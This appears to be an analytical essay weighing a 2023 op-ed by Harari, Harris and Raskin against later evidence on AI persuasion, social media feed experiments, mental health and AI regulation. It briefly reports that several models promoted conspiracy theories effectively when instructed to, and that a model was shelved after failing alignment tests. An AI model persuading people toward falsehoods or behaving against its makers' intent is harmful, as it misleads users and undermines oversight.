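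### The forecast for 2028

Harari, Harris and Raskin write that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". Giansiracusa answered "Nope", pointing out that Barack Obama's campaign already used data and algorithms in 2008. He said campaigns in 2028 would have fancier tools but still have human managers.

Much depends on what "run" means, since AI is already doing some of the work of talking to voters. Hackenburg's 2026 study cites reports that campaigns use it to hold two-way text conversations with voters. One of these reports, by a company called Convos, is a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Campaigns also have a financial reason to use AI more. Simon cites an estimate by Chen's team that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional methods. That saving is useful but would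 hardly make human campaigners obsolete.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were an obvious opportunity to see whether AI could persuade voters. Two weeks later, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, pointed out that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world could now use persuasive AI, and found no evidence of it working in real-world use. This doesn't prove that it had no effect, since a shift of a point or two caused by private messages would be easy to miss. A campaign in which AI had taken over the strategy, the budget and the message would be much harder to miss. The essay's forecast will almost certainly fail if it meant that kind of takeover, but it could still come true if it meant only that software would handle most of a campaign's contact with voters.

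### How Harari has changed the claim

Harari's book *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, puts more weight on AI as an agent that can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself. In the 2026 interview with Klein, Harari contrasted AI with an atomic bomb, which cannot decide whom to bomb, and compared its arrival to a wave of immigrants who might be loyal to no country.

Harari also said that technology companies were moving from competing for attention to competing for intimacy. He argued that a best friend who drops hints over weeks or months might change someone's mind even if an article doesn't, and that AI was "poised to grab that power". Six months later, Velez and colleagues published a test of something very similar and found that the hints had almost no effect. However, their participants were using an assistant and had not formed an intimate relationship with it.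 Harari worries most about children who grow up with AI companions and learn from them what a relationship is, and an eight-week experiment on one economic policy provides little evidence about that.

Harari has become a little more hopeful about truth. Klein suggested that chatbots might draw people back toward consensus answers, and Harari thought this was possible because it is hard to train a model to lie about one subject and stay reliable on the rest. Costello's experiments give some reason for doubt, since several leading models promoted conspiracy theories effectively when the researchers simply instructed them to.

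Harari's boldest prediction in the interview was that AI, which he described as "language liberating itself" from human control, would build a financial system too complicated for any person to understand. People would then be like a horse at a market that sees a coin change hands but doesn't know it has just been sold. This could happen without anyone being deceived, so the persuasion experiments neither support nor undermine the prediction. Harari's evidence is the precedent of collateralized debt obligations, which a few mathematicians devised and almost no politician understood. They made people billions of dollars until the system crashed.

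## The social media precedent and the case for slowing deployment

The essay's case for slowing AI deployment rests on precedent, as does Harari's warning about collateralized debt obligations. Harari, Harris and Raskin write that humanity lost its "first contact" with AI, through social media, and must not lose the second. They say that feeds built to get the most reaction harmed politics and mental health, and that by then institutions were too entangled with the platforms to repair the damage.

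The online essay links to three pieces of evidence that social media has done damage. Two are Wall Street Journal reports on what Facebook knew about political division and about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. The third is a poll in which 61 percent of Republicans still believed that Joe Biden had not won the 2020 election fairly, but a poll can't show why people believe something. Much better evidence on how social media feeds affect users began to appear four months after the essay.

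### What experiments on feeds have found

During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who agreed to take part. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw 43 percent less uncivil content but 68.8 percent more content from untrustworthy sources, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological feed did not detectably change their affective polarization, meaning their dislike of people who support the opposing party.

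The project included two more experiments on Facebook feeds. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts, and in the other they cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither change measurably affected polarization. Iyer (2023) notes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that removing reshares also had no detectable effect on whether people thought the election was legitimate. This is a problem for the essay, whose main example of the damage is disagreement over who won elections.

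Meta helped shape the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, thought this had affected the researchers' independence but still called the studies rigorous. The timing may matter more, because the participants were existing users whose habits had formed under the algorithm. The experiments could therefore only show what happens when people stop using it.

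In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on users' politics, much as in the Meta experiments. Switching it on moved people who had been using the chronological feed to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. The algorithm also led people to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues think that switching it off does little because people keep following those accounts. However, only about a quarter of participants had been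 using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may react differently from others.

Neither switch changed affective polarization. Researchers have had to target hostile posts directly to do that. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model flagged posts that combined several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Users who saw far fewer of these posts for a week felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while users who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder.

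The essay's explanation, that platforms promote such posts because they hold people's attention, is less clearly supported. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi's team reported that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An experiment on Bluesky supports the essay better. William Brady's team built an engagement-based feed and tested it in a study of 2,000 users for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, it increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Users came to see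 their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting did not change significantly.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 people and gave most of them one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by only about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the change undoes roughly two and a half years of growth.

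These effects fall far short of unraveling democracy, but the experiments could not have detected damage on that scale. They changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else, including politicians and journalists, kept posting to suit the old algorithms. Stray's team expects a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everybody. Small effects might also add up over time. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), one of Gauthier's team points out that the shifts on X appeared after seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. The effects might equally level off, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to find out.

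The evidence on mental health also points to small average effects. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, combined ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants. Cutting down on social media or giving it up reduced depression symptoms by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Giving up a single platform helped less. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by only 0.06 standard deviations more than people who left for one week.

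Researchers still disagree about what such numbers mean for a whole generation. In one chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), researchers argue that social media contributed substantially to the rise in adolescent mental illness in the 2010s. In another chapter, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1 percent of their sources.

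### Whether entanglement explains the failure

The case for slowing down requires only that social media feeds did real harm that society then found too hard to undo, not that they wrecked democracy. Gauthier's study is good evidence that this can happen on a small scale, since turning the algorithm off did not reverse the effects of turning it on.

Harari, Harris and Raskin are also right that governments acted late. The Star's *World Happiness Report says social media makes teens unhappy* (2026) reports that by March 2026, Greece, France, Spain and Portugal were considering age limits for social media, and a US trial was about to settle whether Instagram and YouTube are dangerously addictive to young people. Australia had already restricted access for under-16s, the subject of *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*. The essay's complaint that the harm "hasn't been addressed"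 is therefore no longer quite true, but the long delay fits its warning.

Other factors may explain the delay better than entanglement does. In 1996, before social media existed, the US Congress adopted Section 230, which generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) argues that this immunity allowed platforms to become sources of disinformation, extremism and risks to children's mental health. Facebook executives also rejected possible solutions, according to the Wall Street Journal report on division that the essay links to. Outsiders could rarely measure the harm because, as *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025) points out, experiments on a platform generally need its cooperation.

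Some of the fixes now look unlikely to drive users away. Brady's team also designed a Bluesky feed that limited the influence of extreme users, and after the election people enjoyed the platform more with it than with the engagement-based feed. The alternative rankings in Stray's experiment reduced time on Facebook by less than half a minute a day and slightly increased time on X, although users reported somewhat worse experiences. If a company can make its feed less hostile with so little loss of users' time or enjoyment, society's dependence on the feed is probably not what prevents the change.

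Each explanation favors a different remedy. If the problem is entanglement, the case for holding a product back is strong. If it is legal immunity or a lack of outside evidence, governments could make companies liable or require them to open their systems to researchers, and neither requires slower deployment.

How far the precedent applies to chatbots is also uncertain, because they usually write in response to a person's request. X's algorithm had lasting effects through the accounts people followed, and chatbots have no exact equivalent, so the persuasion experiments are a better guide to how chatbots affect opinions. Giansiracusa also objected to the op-ed's neat division between a first and second contact with AI, since social media companies already used language models such as Facebook's RoBERTa. The commercial pressure to reach everyone before anybody has studied the product is the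 part of the precedent that applies most directly.

### Testing a culture like a patient

Giansiracusa liked the comparison with drug testing, but it is hard to turn into a rule. Regulators approve a drug for a particular condition, using trials that compare patients who took it with patients who did not. People use a general-purpose model for many purposes, such as writing code, tutoring children and drafting campaign speeches, and its maker may replace it within months. The essay's main concern is harm to whole cultures, and no trial can compare a culture that has the model with the same culture without it.

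If a regulator had required a seven-week trial of ranked feeds before allowing them, Gauthier's results suggest that it would have found higher engagement, a small shift in opinion and no change in polarization. The regulator might well have approved the product that the essay blames for unraveling democracy.

Testing works better for narrower harms. A simple check would have caught the Snapchat chatbot that encouraged a supposed 13-year-old to go away with an adult. But a model could pass many such checks without anyone knowing whether a culture could "safely absorb" it. The essay doesn't specify who would judge that. Parents, newspapers and political parties in the same country would give different answers, and whoever had the final say would gain considerable power over what everyone else could use. Lemieux, the Econlib critic who wanted to leave AI free, feared that kind of power.

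### The costs of going slower

Slowing down also delays benefits. Harari, Harris and Raskin reply that benefits are worth little if the foundation collapses, but this is persuasive only if collapse is a serious possibility. If the harm turns out to be closer to the effects researchers have measured for social media feeds, delaying a cancer drug could easily do more damage. But laboratories can use AI to look for cancer drugs without a chatbot in every phone, so slowing public deployment would delay far fewer benefits than stopping research.

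Harari, Harris and Raskin reply to the concern about China by arguing that uncontrolled deployment could itself make the West lose. This argument has a similar weakness, because it holds only if deployment damages Western institutions more than it helps Western economies, and if China avoids the same damage.

Giansiracusa thought Harari, Harris and Raskin had misdescribed the problem of control. They ask why anyone should believe that humanity can align AI "to our benefit". Giansiracusa expected chatbots to serve their owners' profits, and thought the hard part was "deciding whose benefit they'll be aligned with". Delay alone does not settle this, because a company that waits a year before releasing a product can spend that year making it more profitable.

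### What governments and companies have done since

More than a billion people now use AI, so the world has not waited in the way Harari, Harris and Raskin asked. Governments and companies have adopted some measures that resemble this request, though nobody has shown that the essay influenced those measures.

The state laws mostly require disclosure. California's governor signed an AI safety law in 2025, as Akhil reported, and since January 2026 large developers there have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These rules would have helped with the secrecy around social media feeds, but they don't limit how quickly companies deploy AI.

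The federal government has come closer to checking models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any such requirement. Thirty days is long enough to test a model's capabilities but too short to learn how years of use will affect a society.

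Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closer to the drug comparison because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which is closer to the training pause than to the essay. Transformer (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither was law in early December.

Companies have sometimes chosen to delay their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, not whether schools or elections can cope with it.

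In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the US announced a channel for discussing incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). These talks weaken the assumption that China would never discuss limits. But the two countries have not announced an agreement to deploy AI more slowly, so a country that slowed down alone would still risk its lead.

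### What the authors ask for now

Harris and Raskin's organization, the Center for Humane Technology, now puts much of its effort into liability. In 2024 it published a framework for applying product liability law to AI, which its *Areas of Work* presents as a way to reward careful development over "speed at any cost". Harris and Raskin have since introduced a broader plan in *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, with seven principles for building, deploying and governing AI through norms, laws and product design. For lawmakers, the center's *AI Legislative Guide* covers more immediate problems, including job loss and the effects of AI on children.

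Liability would partly address Giansiracusa's concern, since a company would have to pay when its product made money at its users' expense. No one would have to decide in advance what a culture can absorb. But courts are much better at dealing with injuries to individuals than with harm to society as a whole. The parents of a child harmed by a chatbot could sue its maker, whereas it is hard to see who would sue over a decline in public debate.

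In October 2025, Harari went further and signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable. Nolan (2025) reported on the letter in Fortune's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, and Akhil soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* quotes Harari as saying that superintelligence "would likely break the very operating system of human civilization". He wanted companies to build controllable AI tools instead. The 2023 essay used the same metaphor, but there the threat came from chatbots people were already using, which the letter's ban would not cover.
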